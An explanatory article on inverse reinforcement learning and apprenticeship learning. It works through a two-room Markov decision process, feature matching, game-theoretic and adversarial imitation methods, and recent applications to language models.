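# Apprenticeship learning and inverse reinforcement learning: inferring an agent's preferences from its behaviour, and why the answer is not unique

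## What does it mean to infer preferences from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's preferences from its behaviour. The agent, or demonstrator, may be a person, an animal or a program, and it need not be skilled or intend to teach. A reward function assigns a number to each situation. The learner, which may be a person or a program, watches the agent and looks for a reward function under which its behaviour makes sense as an attempt to collect a high total. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a known reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high total. Apprenticeship learning is related to IRL but has a more practical aim, which is to use demonstrations to find a way of acting that does about as well as the demonstrator, as measured by the demonstrator's own reward function.

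People can often recognise good behaviour without being able to put numbers on what makes it good. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a crowded freeway. A designer might award +1 for an action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 for an action that does the opposite. This reward leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind, and each term added to it needs tuning against the others. A learner can instead try to infer the trade-offs from existing recordings of real drivers on entry ramps. Barnes and colleagues did this for route choice, in the largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). They fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations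 improved route quality by 16–24%.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell stated the problem in 1998, and Ramachandran and Amir repeat his statement in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner has a record of how the agent behaves over time and in varied circumstances, a record of what its senses take in, and a model of the environment, and must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. The learner needs the sensory record because a driver who fails to brake for a cyclist may care little about cyclists or may not have seen this one, and the behaviour is the same in both cases. It needs the model because someone who doesn't know what a pedal does can't infer anything about a driver's wishes from seeing the driver press it.

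Researchers studied this question before it was called inverse reinforcement learning. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started from an optimal policy and the constraints of a control problem, looked for the criteria that lead to that policy, and found ways to solve some simple cases. A year later, Rudolf Kalman raised the question for quadratic costs, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. A quadratic cost is a weighted sum of a controller's squared errors and the squared effort it uses to correct them. An autopilot that corrects every small drift at once looks like one with a large weight on drift and a small weight on effort. Kalman wanted to know whether an observer could recover the weights themselves.

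Economists had their own version of the problem, in which they inferred utility instead of cost. Cao and colleagues mention Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 work on problems where each action has an immediate outcome, and Sargent's 1978 work on labour demand over time. Rawat and Rust trace another line from McFadden's 1973 model of choice among discrete options to Rust's 1987 extension of it to sequences of choices. Economists usually inferred preferences to make predictions. Gillingham and colleagues, for instance, estimated Danish consumers' preferences for cars under one of the world's highest new-car taxes, and then computed what would happen under lower taxes, for which there was very little Danish data. Ng and Russell brought the problem into machine learning with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000.

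### An agent in two rooms

Most work on IRL describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process, and an example with two states is enough to show every part of such a process.

A state, s, describes the present situation, and an action, a, is something the agent can do in that state. The transition probability T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything about the past that affects what happens next. For example, suppose the states are two rooms, A and B, and the agent can stay or move. Moving always takes it to the other room, so T(B | A, move) = 1, and staying always keeps it where it is.

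A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and the agent's actions in them. The trajectory to explain here is (A, move), (B, stay), (B, stay) and so on, in which the agent goes to B and stays there. A policy, π, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. If the agent always takes the same action in state s, π(s) can denote that action. In this example, π(A) = move and π(B) = stay.

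The reward function and the discount factor represent what the agent wants. The reward function R(s) gives a number for each state. It can also depend on the action, but Ramachandran and Amir leave the action out, as does the example, because observers typically have little information about the value of actions as such and a richer function would make overfitting more likely. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to present ones, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, the value used throughout the example, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 one step ahead and about 0.35 ten steps ahead.

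The value function V^π(s) is the discounted total that an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], with s₀ = s

The total from here equals the reward here plus the discounted total from the next state onwards. Written out, that is the Bellman equation, with the sum running over the possible next states s′:

V^π(s) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′)

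The Q-function is the same total for an agent that takes some action a now, whatever π prescribes, and follows π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′)

An optimal policy, π*, has the highest value any policy can achieve in every state. A policy is optimal exactly when, in each state, no action has a higher Q-value than the one the policy picks. Checking single actions is enough, because if no single departure from the policy increases the value, no combination of departures does.

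Now let R(A) = 0 and R(B) = 1. An agent that stays in B for ever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. From A it collects nothing on the first step and then gets what B is worth, one step late: 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it dawdles in A for a step before moving, it gets 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is worse than 9. If it leaves B for a step and then comes back, it gets 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, which is worse than 10. The observed policy passes the test. With only four deterministic policies available, the whole field fits in a table:

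| Policy | Value from A | Value from B |
|---|---|---|
| Move in A, stay in B (observed) | 9 | 10 |
| Stay in A, stay in B | 0 | 10 |
| Move in A, move in B | 4.74 | 5.26 |
| Stay in A, move in B | 0 | 1 |

So a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B explains the behaviour, as do many other rewards. This conclusion depends on a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how an agent's reward function determines its behaviour. Here we assume that the agent acts optimally. A clumsy or confused agent could walk to B and stay there while preferring A.

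### What a reward function takes for granted

A reward function, which assigns numbers to states, is a rather particular way to represent what an agent wants. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treat IRL as a case of an older statistical problem, finding out which events a decision maker prefers and by how much. They separate the agent's unknown preferences, which the reward function represents, from the known dynamics of the environment, which the transition probabilities describe. This separation is one attraction of using a reward function.

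Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preferences over behaviour it represents. If B's reward were 7 instead of 1, every value in the table would be seven times as large, but the ranking of the policies would not change.

Such numbers cannot represent every preference. Abel and Ho report a theorem by Abel and colleagues that in any finite environment of this kind, there is a way to divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no Markov reward function (one that depends only on the latest experience) reproduces. In the two-room example, suppose the agent starts in A, and somebody approves of "stay in A, stay in B" but disapproves of "stay in A, move in B". Both policies keep the agent in A forever, so they earn the same total under every reward function, and no reward function can rank one above the other.

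That is a slightly cheap counterexample, since the two policies differ only in a room the agent never enters. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, find failures of this type unsatisfying and start instead from preferences over histories, meaning whole sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between them. They first require the four classical conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

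- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles, even if only to find them equally good.
- Transitivity: its preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: if it prefers one gamble to another, it still does when the same third outcome dilutes both in the same proportion.
- Continuity: if it ranks three gambles, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

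An agent that meets all four conditions acts as if it had a utility u for each history and maximised expected utility. The change in utility at each step is not yet a reward in the IRL sense, because it may depend on everything that has happened so far. To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Adding the same experience t to the start of two histories must change the strength of the agent's preference between them by a factor γ(t) that depends only on t. Utility then builds up step by step, as u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). They prove that the five conditions are necessary and sufficient for utility to take this form. A constant discount factor, such as 0.9, requires a further assumption, because their γ may differ from one experience to the next.

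Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis adopt the additive, discounted form, but mention in passing an agent that it does not suit, one that collects gold coins in a maze with traps. The agent's utility is the logarithm of the number of coins if it gets out, and zero if it doesn't. Suppose each further coin carries a one-in-ten risk of a trap. With two coins, continuing for one more is worth 0.9 × log 3 ≈ 0.99 (in natural logarithms) and leaving is worth log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the agent continues. With six coins, continuing is worth 0.9 × log 7 ≈ 1.75 and leaving is worth log 6 ≈ 1.79, so it leaves. A learner who records only the agent's location will see it make different choices at the same junction. A reward function over locations can explain both choices only by making them exactly equal in value, even though the agent prefers one of them each time.

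The agent violates the fifth condition. Take two histories in which it leaves with one coin and with two. Adding "picks up a coin" to the start of both reduces the difference in utility from log 2 − log 1 ≈ 0.69 to log 3 − log 2 ≈ 0.41, which multiplies the difference by about 0.59. For histories that end with one coin and with nine, the multiplier is about 0.73, so no single γ(t) fits both pairs. We can fix this by including the number of coins in the state, giving the logarithm of that number as a reward at the exit, and dropping the discounting. But then the learner has to be told in advance that the coins matter, which is part of what it was supposed to find out.

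*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) warns IRL practitioners that a reward function may capture an agent's preferences badly unless those preferences meet an additivity condition as well as the four classical conditions. A good fit to the agent's behaviour is little evidence that the reward captures its preferences. Any deterministic policy that depends only on the present state is optimal for a reward that gives +1 when the agent follows the policy and −1 when it doesn't, whatever the agent actually wanted.

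### Learning the reward and learning how to act

Ramachandran and Amir distinguish two tasks. In reward learning, the goal is to estimate the reward function itself, as when a psychologist models how animals learn or a poker program is designed to exploit an opponent's preference for certain hands. In apprenticeship learning, the learner must decide how to act, and the demonstrator's reward function matters only because it helps with that decision.

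Ramachandran and Amir think an apprentice usually does better to learn the reward than to copy the policy, because the reward is more compact and the apprentice can use it to compute a new policy when the environment changes. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the same point, that even a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless. Suppose the two rooms change so that "move" keeps the agent where it is and "stay" sends it to the other room. A learner that copied the policy would still choose "move" in A and remain there, while one that had inferred R(A) = 0 and R(B) = 1 would compute a new policy and choose "stay" to reach B.

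The two tasks also call for different measures of error. For reward learning, Ramachandran and Amir measure the distance between the estimated reward function and the true one. For apprenticeship learning, they measure how much value the learner's policy loses compared with the best policy, under the true reward. If the true rewards are 0 in A and 1 in B, an apprentice that shuttles between the rooms forever loses 9 − 4.74 = 4.26 when it starts in A. A learner that estimates R(A) = −3 and R(B) = 5 has both rewards badly wrong, but its policy loses nothing because it goes to B and stays there, as the best policy does.

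## How can a learner match an expert without knowing the expert's reward?

The learner that estimated rewards of −3 and 5 found the right policy by luck. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes a method that doesn't rely on luck. The learner looks for a policy that does about as well as the demonstrator under every reward function in a large class. If the demonstrator's own reward function is in that class, the learner doesn't need to know which one it is.

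To define the class, they describe each state by k features, which are numbers between 0 and 1. In driving, one feature might be 1 when the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise. The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

The learner knows the features φ but not the weights w. The absolute values of the weights must sum to at most 1, because otherwise multiplying the reward by a thousand would also multiply every loss by a thousand. Abbeel and Ng call the demonstrator an expert but don't require it to be optimal.

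In the two-room example, let the first feature be 1 in A and 0 in B, and let the second be 0 in A and 1 in B. The weights (0, 1) then give the reward used so far, 0 in A and 1 in B.

### Why matching the features is enough

The feature expectations of a policy, μ(π), are the discounted feature totals that an agent following the policy can expect to collect:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

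The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum, and the value of the policy is

E[ w·φ(s₀) + γw·φ(s₁) + γ²w·φ(s₂) + … ] = w·μ(π)

This separates what the learner doesn't know, w, from what it can work out. It can compute μ for any policy of its own, and it can estimate the demonstrator's μ by averaging the feature totals over the recorded trajectories. For an agent that starts in A, the totals are:

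| Policy | Total for A | Total for B | Value if w = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to B and stay (observed) | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Stay in A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuttle between the rooms | 5.26 | 4.74 | 4.74 |

Write μ_E for the demonstrator's feature expectations, and suppose the learner finds a policy π̃ whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of them. Then for every allowed w,

|w·μ(π̃) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ 1 × ε = ε

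The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The second step holds because the length of w is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which is at most 1. So the learner's value is within ε of the demonstrator's, whatever the true weights are. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still introduces apprenticeship learning with this inequality.

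We can check this with the shuttling policy. Its totals differ from the demonstrator's by (4.26, −4.26), a vector of length 6.03, so its reward can't be more than 6.03 below the demonstrator's under any allowed weights. Under the weights (0, 1), it is 4.26 below.

The guarantee depends on how well the features capture the true reward. Suppose the learner's only feature were "is in the building", which is 1 in both rooms. Every policy would then have a total of 10, so a learner that stayed in A forever would match the demonstrator's total exactly. Abbeel and Ng show that the extra loss is limited if the true reward is nearly a weighted sum of the features, because the loss grows in proportion to the largest error in any state. A separate feature for every state and action would remove the problem, but the learner would then have a great many totals to match.

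### Finding a policy that matches

The algorithm builds up a list of policies:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Guess weights w, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by as large a margin as possible.
3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward w·φ(s).
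5. Compute its feature expectations, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step, which computes a candidate reward that would explain why the demonstrator does better than the alternatives. It does this by finding the widest gap between the demonstrator's point μ_E and the points on the list, the same calculation that a support vector machine (a standard kind of classifier) performs. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler "projection" version, which sets w to the difference between μ_E and the nearest point reached so far. This version converged slightly faster in their tests.

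In the two-room example, the algorithm starts with the policy of staying in A, which has feature expectations (10, 0). The demonstrator's are (1, 9), and the weights that best separate the two points are (−0.71, 0.71), with a margin of 12.7. The best policy under these weights is to move to B and stay there. Its feature expectations are also (1, 9), so the margin falls to zero and the algorithm stops. The learner now has the demonstrator's policy, but its weights differ from the demonstrator's, which are (0, 1).

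Sometimes no single policy on the list matches the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator always waits in A for one step before moving to B, which gives it totals of (1.9, 8.1). The algorithm finds the same two policies as before, with totals of (10, 0) and (1, 9), and the demonstrator's totals lie on the line between them. The learner therefore mixes the two policies by choosing at random once, at the start, to go to B with probability 0.9 or stay in A for ever with probability 0.1. Its expected totals are 0.9 × (1, 9) + 0.1 × (10, 0) = (1.9, 8.1), the same as the demonstrator's. It therefore has the same expected value under any weights, although the demonstrator always reaches B and the learner fails to one time in ten. If that is unacceptable, a person can inspect the policies on the list and choose one. For any allowed weights, at least one of them does as well as the demonstrator to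 within ε, but which one depends on the weights.

The algorithm always stops. The demonstrator's own policy is among the candidates in step 4, so the new policy scores at least as well as the demonstrator under the current weights. Some mixture of the new policy with the old ones must then lie closer to μ_E than anything before it. Abbeel and Ng prove that the distance shrinks by at least a fixed factor each time, so that the number of rounds is at most of the order of

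k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log( k / (ε(1 − γ)) )

They also prove that the learner succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations, m, satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

The largest total a feature can reach is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 in the two rooms, so ε(1 − γ) is the tolerated error as a fraction of that maximum. Halving this fraction quadruples the number of demonstrations needed. Doubling the number of features, k, slightly more than doubles the number of demonstrations, while reducing the chance of failure, δ, adds few because δ appears only inside the logarithm. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so a learner needs no more demonstrations in a huge world than in a small one if the same features describe both, although step 4 may take far more computing.

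These are very cautious worst-case figures. With 64 features, a tolerance of one tenth and 95% confidence, the second formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations, and the proof of the first gives an upper limit of about 56,000 rounds.

### A grid and a highway

In practice the method needed much less. Abbeel and Ng first tested it on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions with one feature each. About one region in ten had a reward. The agent could try to move in four directions, but 30% of its attempts ended in a random move. The learner knew these movement rules and saw trajectories from an optimal demonstrator.

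The experiment compared apprenticeship learning with three ways of copying the demonstrator. One repeated the demonstrator's action in any cell where it had seen the demonstrator, and acted at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule for each region, either the demonstrator's most frequent action there or a random choice with the demonstrator's frequencies. Apprenticeship learning came close to the demonstrator's performance after only a few trajectories, far fewer than the cell-by-cell copier needed. It needed even fewer when told which regions had rewards. The region-by-region copiers never reached that performance, because one rule per region can't express a good route. The test favours apprenticeship learning, since the rewards really were a weighted sum of the features. Its advantage over cell-by-cell copying was to be expected, because only 64 weights determined the rewards,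 while there were 16,384 cells to copy.

The second test was a driving simulator, in which the car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. It could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. One of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The learner had 15 features, five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. After 30 rounds, the researchers picked a policy by inspection. Nobody had written down a true reward, so they couldn't measure the loss, but they judged that the learner had reproduced every style. Their results for collisions were:

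| Style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learner | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.0767 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.2340 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.1056 |
| Off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.1079 |
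| Middle lane, ignoring all other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.0094 |

The first four weights have the signs one would expect. The middle-lane driver ignores other cars, so its weight on collisions should be zero, but the learned weight is slightly positive. The learned weights also penalise the right lane (−0.51) almost twice as heavily as the left (−0.28), though the driver never entered either. The imitation still works, because the learner stays in the middle lane all the time, as the demonstrator did. But if the car had an accelerator, a learner that optimised these weights might have a reason to use it to hit more cars. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory "makes no guarantee about any set of weights".

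### Doing better than the demonstrator

Matching the expert can make the learner do worse than it could. In the dawdler example, one of the learner's two policies goes straight to B and is worth 9 under the weights (0, 1), but the learner mixes it with a worse one, which lowers its value to the dawdler's 8.1. Syed and Schapire point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) that the guarantee keeps the apprentice's value from being much higher than the expert's as well as much lower.

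Their remedy is to assume that the learner knows the sign of every weight. It knows, for instance, that speed is good and collisions are bad, other things being equal, but not how much each one matters. After flipping the bad features, all the weights are zero or positive, and Syed and Schapire scale them to add up to 1. They then treat the problem as a game. The learner chooses a mixture of policies, ψ, an opponent chooses the weights that make the learner look worst beside the demonstrator, and the learner tries to maximise what is left:

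v* = max over ψ of min over w of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ]

This value is never negative, because for any fixed weights some policy does at least as well as the demonstrator. It can be positive, for example when the learner knows that being in A is bad or irrelevant and that being in B is good. With the sign of the first feature flipped, the dawdler's totals are (−1.9, 8.1), and going straight to B gives (−1, 9). The direct route scores 0.9 higher on both features, so it beats the dawdler by 0.9 under any weights the opponent can choose.

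To find such a policy, the algorithm starts with equal weights on all k features and computes the best policy for those weights. It then shifts weight from features on which this policy does better than the demonstrator to those on which it does worse, and repeats both steps. The final policy is to choose one of the computed policies at random and follow it. The number of rounds grows with ln k instead of k ln k. For 64 features, that is about 4 instead of 266, before multiplying by the other factors.

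Syed and Schapire compared their method with Abbeel and Ng's in their own driving simulator. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored collisions, averaging 1.1 per second. Abbeel and Ng's method matched that rate, while theirs drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. A second demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. Abbeel and Ng's method copied this too, while theirs drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road.

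In the last result, the learner did better than the bad driver because the designers knew the signs. Syed and Schapire also ran their algorithm with no demonstrator, and it again drove at medium speed without collisions or leaving the road. If the bad driver really did want to hit cars, the learner did much worse by the driver's own reward, and the guarantee doesn't apply because one of the signs was wrong. For a feature whose sign is uncertain, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces v* to zero, and the learner goes back to mimicking the demonstrator.

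### Matching everything the demonstrator does

Both methods depend on someone choosing good features. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, avoid this by matching the occupancy measure, which is the discounted number of times an agent takes each action in each state. In the two rooms, the observed agent's occupancy measure is 1 for moving in A, 9 for staying in B and 0 for everything else. Matching it is equivalent to using one feature for each pair of state and action, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same total discounted reward under any reward function of states and actions.

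Ho and Ermon prove that IRL already does this when the reward is unrestricted. Their proof uses maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that the demonstrator chooses with some randomness. If a learner infers a reward this way and then computes the best policy for it under the same assumption, that policy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Ho and Ermon also show that the methods of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire fit the same scheme, with the reward restricted to weighted sums of features.

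An exact match is a bad goal when data are limited, because the learner would have to avoid every situation missing from the recordings. Ho and Ermon's algorithm, GAIL, therefore trains two neural networks against each other, a policy and a discriminator. The discriminator receives a state and an action and estimates whether they came from the demonstrator or the learner. The policy receives a higher reward for behaviour that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator, and training alternates between the two networks. If the policy eventually matches the demonstrator, the discriminator can do no better than assign equal probability to each source. Used as a reward function, it then gives every state and action the same reward, so a perfect imitator can end up without having learned what the demonstrator wanted.

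On nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, however few demonstrations it had. On a simulated humanoid it equalled the demonstrator, while behavioural cloning (training a network to predict the demonstrator's action in each state) never exceeded 60% of the demonstrator's performance. On a task called Ant, both older methods, which use fixed features, did worse than acting at random. On one task, Reacher, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL also needs a lot of practice in the environment, about as much as it took to train the demonstrators from the true reward.

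### Recent work

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of learning from recorded states and actions, has two main strands, behavioural cloning and the adversarial methods that grew out of GAIL. Cloning is simpler, but a small error can lead the learner into a state the demonstrator never reached. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robotics, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp and warns that a low error on the recordings doesn't guarantee success on the task.

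Recent work has also returned to feature matching. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) uses the gap between the demonstrator's feature totals and the learner's as the weights, much as Abbeel and Ng's projection version does, but a neural network learns the features. The method needs no discriminator and no record of the demonstrator's actions. With a single demonstration per task, it outperformed its competitors by 16% on average across ten simulated control tasks.

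Much of the newest work concerns language models, which usually learn from example answers by supervised fine-tuning, a form of cloning. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats learning from such answers as apprenticeship learning and shows that a learner can sometimes match the demonstrator's reward even when it can't learn to copy the demonstrator. In the paper's simplest case, every answer to every question is correct. A learner that knows this can do well without demonstrations, but if there are infinitely many questions, no number of demonstrations would teach it how often a particular demonstrator gives each answer.

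For harder cases they propose a method close to Syed and Schapire's. The learner starts with a finite list of candidate rewards, each of which marks answers as right or wrong, and gives them equal weight. It chooses the answer that candidates with the most total weight mark as right. It then sees a correct answer from the demonstrator, but never learns whether its own answer was correct. It discards every candidate that marks the demonstrator's answer as wrong, and doubles the weight of those that mark it as right but the learner's answer as wrong. The total weight never grows, while the weight of the true reward doubles with each mistake, so a learner with a million candidates makes fewer than 20 mistakes.

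In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) apply feature matching to the text a language model writes. They take the features from the internal activations of a frozen copy of the model, and train the model to produce answers with the same average features as the reference answers. On coding questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 54.8%, compared with 48.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 53.5% after reinforcement learning with a reward for passing tests. They have tried the method only on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and each training update takes longer than in supervised fine-tuning.

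GAIL also has a counterpart in language model training. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) train one language model to answer and another to judge whether an answer came from the reference set. The judge's estimate is the only reward for a correctly formatted answer. On four-digit multiplication, this matched training with a reward for correct products. On a task of writing arithmetic expressions that reach a target number, training with the largest judge, which has 32 billion parameters, gave better results after 4,000 steps than training with the exact reward. Smaller judges did less well, which suggests that the method is limited by how much the judge can infer from examples about what makes an answer good.

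## What does apprenticeship learning assume that inverse reinforcement learning does not?

Apprenticeship learning assumes that the demonstrator performs well enough to be worth matching. It also assumes that the learner will act in the same environment or a similar one, that the reward belongs to a known family (usually weighted sums of known features), and that success is measured by the value the learner obtains. When the goal is only to infer what an agent prefers, inverse reinforcement learning can largely do without these assumptions. The agent might be a worm, a poker opponent or a driver nobody wants to copy, and the learner may never have to act.

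Inferring preferences requires its own assumption, a behavioural model of how rewards lead to actions. Without such a model, an action is not evidence about a reward. An apprentice that simply matches the demonstrator does not need one.

| Assumption | Apprenticeship learning by matching | IRL as preference inference |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator's performance is worth reaching | Yes, or the result is useless | No |
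| The learner will act in the same or a similar environment | Yes | No |
| The reward is a weighted sum of known features | Usually | Optional |
| Success means value obtained | Yes | No, it means getting the reward right |
| Rewards lead to actions in a known way | No | Yes |

### What the original papers require

Abbeel and Ng require the expert only to be "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise a reward, and their proof doesn't use even that assumption. The guarantee holds however the demonstrator chose its actions. Suppose the agent in the two rooms starts in A and tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to stay or move. After the first step it is equally likely to be in either room, so its expected totals are 5.5 for A and 4.5 for B. A learner that matches them gets 4.5 under the weights (0, 1), as guaranteed, but it could have had 9 by going straight to B.

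The guarantee also covers other people's rewards, as long as they are weighted sums of the same features. A learner that has matched a reckless driver scores about the same as the driver under the driver's own reward, and also under the reward of a passenger who wants a safe trip, where both score badly. So the theorem holds even for a very poor demonstrator, although the learned policy would be undesirable.

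The theorem does depend on the environment. Abbeel and Ng give the learner the demonstrator's Markov decision process without its reward function, so the states, actions, transition probabilities and starting conditions are all the same. Events can vary by chance within that process, but the process itself can't change. Chance variation alone can defeat some kinds of copying. Abbeel and Ng cite earlier work by Atkeson and Schaal, who penalised a robot arm for departing from a demonstrated trajectory. They point out that blindly following a trajectory would fail on a highway because the traffic is different each time.

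Assuming a known family of rewards distinguishes apprenticeship learning from inverse reinforcement learning less clearly. Abbeel and Ng assume known features, while Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, also treat the case in which every state has its own reward. But apprenticeship learning can allow this too, by giving every state its own feature. And inferring preferences still requires choosing what a state includes. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how the roundworm *C. elegans* moves across a plate that is warmer at one end. They described a worm's state by the temperature and its rate of change, and left out position because a worm can't tell where it is on the plate. If the worms also cared about humidity, no reward over these states could express that.

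### Why preference inference needs a behavioural model

Suppose a learner watches the agent move from A to B and then stay there for nine more steps. If the agent acts optimally, B is at least as rewarding as A. If it is minimising its total reward, A is at least as rewarding as B. If it tosses a coin at every step, these ten actions had a probability of 1 in 1,024 whatever the rewards were, so they reveal nothing about the rewards. A matching apprentice would go to B and stay there in all three cases.

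The early papers on IRL make different assumptions about this link. Ng and Russell infer a reward from "observed, optimal behavior", a stricter requirement on the demonstrator than Abbeel and Ng's. Ramachandran and Amir let the expert make mistakes, but they assume that it is trying to maximise its reward, that it doesn't make random moves to explore, and that its policy stays the same. In their model, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis use a similar rule and have the learner estimate both the reward and how reliably the agent picks better actions.

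Rawat and Rust liken imitation learning to what economists call reduced-form work, which summarises how people behave without assuming that they are rational. They liken IRL to structural work, which assumes rationality and infers people's preferences. Structural work lets economists estimate whether a new policy would make people better off, which a summary of behaviour can't show.

An apprentice also needs further assumptions if it tries to outperform the demonstrator on the demonstrator's own reward. Going straight to B improves on the agent that first waits a step in A only if the wait was a mistake. If the agent likes A exactly as much as B, it lost no reward by waiting. Syed and Schapire deal with this by assuming that the learner knows the signs of the weights. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis instead model the mistakes, and in their experiments the learner found policies significantly better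 than the agent's own, judged by the agent's preferences.

### How the two terms get mixed up

The title *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is probably one reason the two problems are confused. It mentions IRL because one step of the algorithm guesses a reward, but the guess need not be right. A wrong guess is harmless for an apprentice, but it would be a failure for a psychologist who wanted to know the reward.

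Authors differ widely in how they use the term "apprenticeship learning". Abbeel and Ng define it as learning from an expert, and give "imitation learning" and "learning from demonstration" as other names for it. Rawat and Rust use it and "behavioural cloning" as names for imitation, which they contrast with IRL. Ramachandran and Amir count it as one of two tasks that IRL accomplishes. Yamaguchi and colleagues treat it as an engineering application of IRL, and give the example of a radio-controlled helicopter that learned to fly itself from rewards inferred from a human expert's flying.

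The term IRL is used somewhat more consistently, although the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* introduces it as "an orthogonal approach to imitation learning", which could mean either an alternative to imitation or another way of doing it. With either term, it helps to check whether the authors measure the accuracy of the reward or the performance of the policy.

### Is a reward the best description of a task?

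If an apprentice only has to perform well, it isn't obvious why it should infer a reward. Abbeel and Ng infer one because the field of reinforcement learning rests on the "presupposition" that the reward function is the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task. Three years later, Ramachandran and Amir wrote that it "generally" is. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, still give compactness and transferability as advantages of inferring rewards instead of skills. "Presupposition" seems more accurate than "generally", because both advantages depend on the task.

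In chess, the reward is more compact than the policy, because the reward is just 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, while nobody could write down a good move for every position. Abbeel and Ng also cite biomechanics, where Hogan explained primates' limb movements by the simple principle that they minimise jerk, or abrupt changes in acceleration. But in the two rooms, the policy is more compact, since it is two yes-or-no choices and the reward is two real numbers. In general, a table with one reward per state is as long as a table with one action per state. The reward is shorter only if most states have no reward, or if a few features account for it. Ramachandran and Amir think many real problems are like this.

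Even when the reward is short, most of the work lies in finding a policy from it. A beginner who knows the rules of chess and wants to win will still lose to a good player. The learner needs a model of the environment or a lot of practice in it, and enough computing power. Rawat and Rust describe a standard method, policy iteration, in which the work per round can grow with the cube of the number of states, so ten times as many states can require a thousand times as much work. A copied policy may take longer to write down, but the learner can use it immediately.

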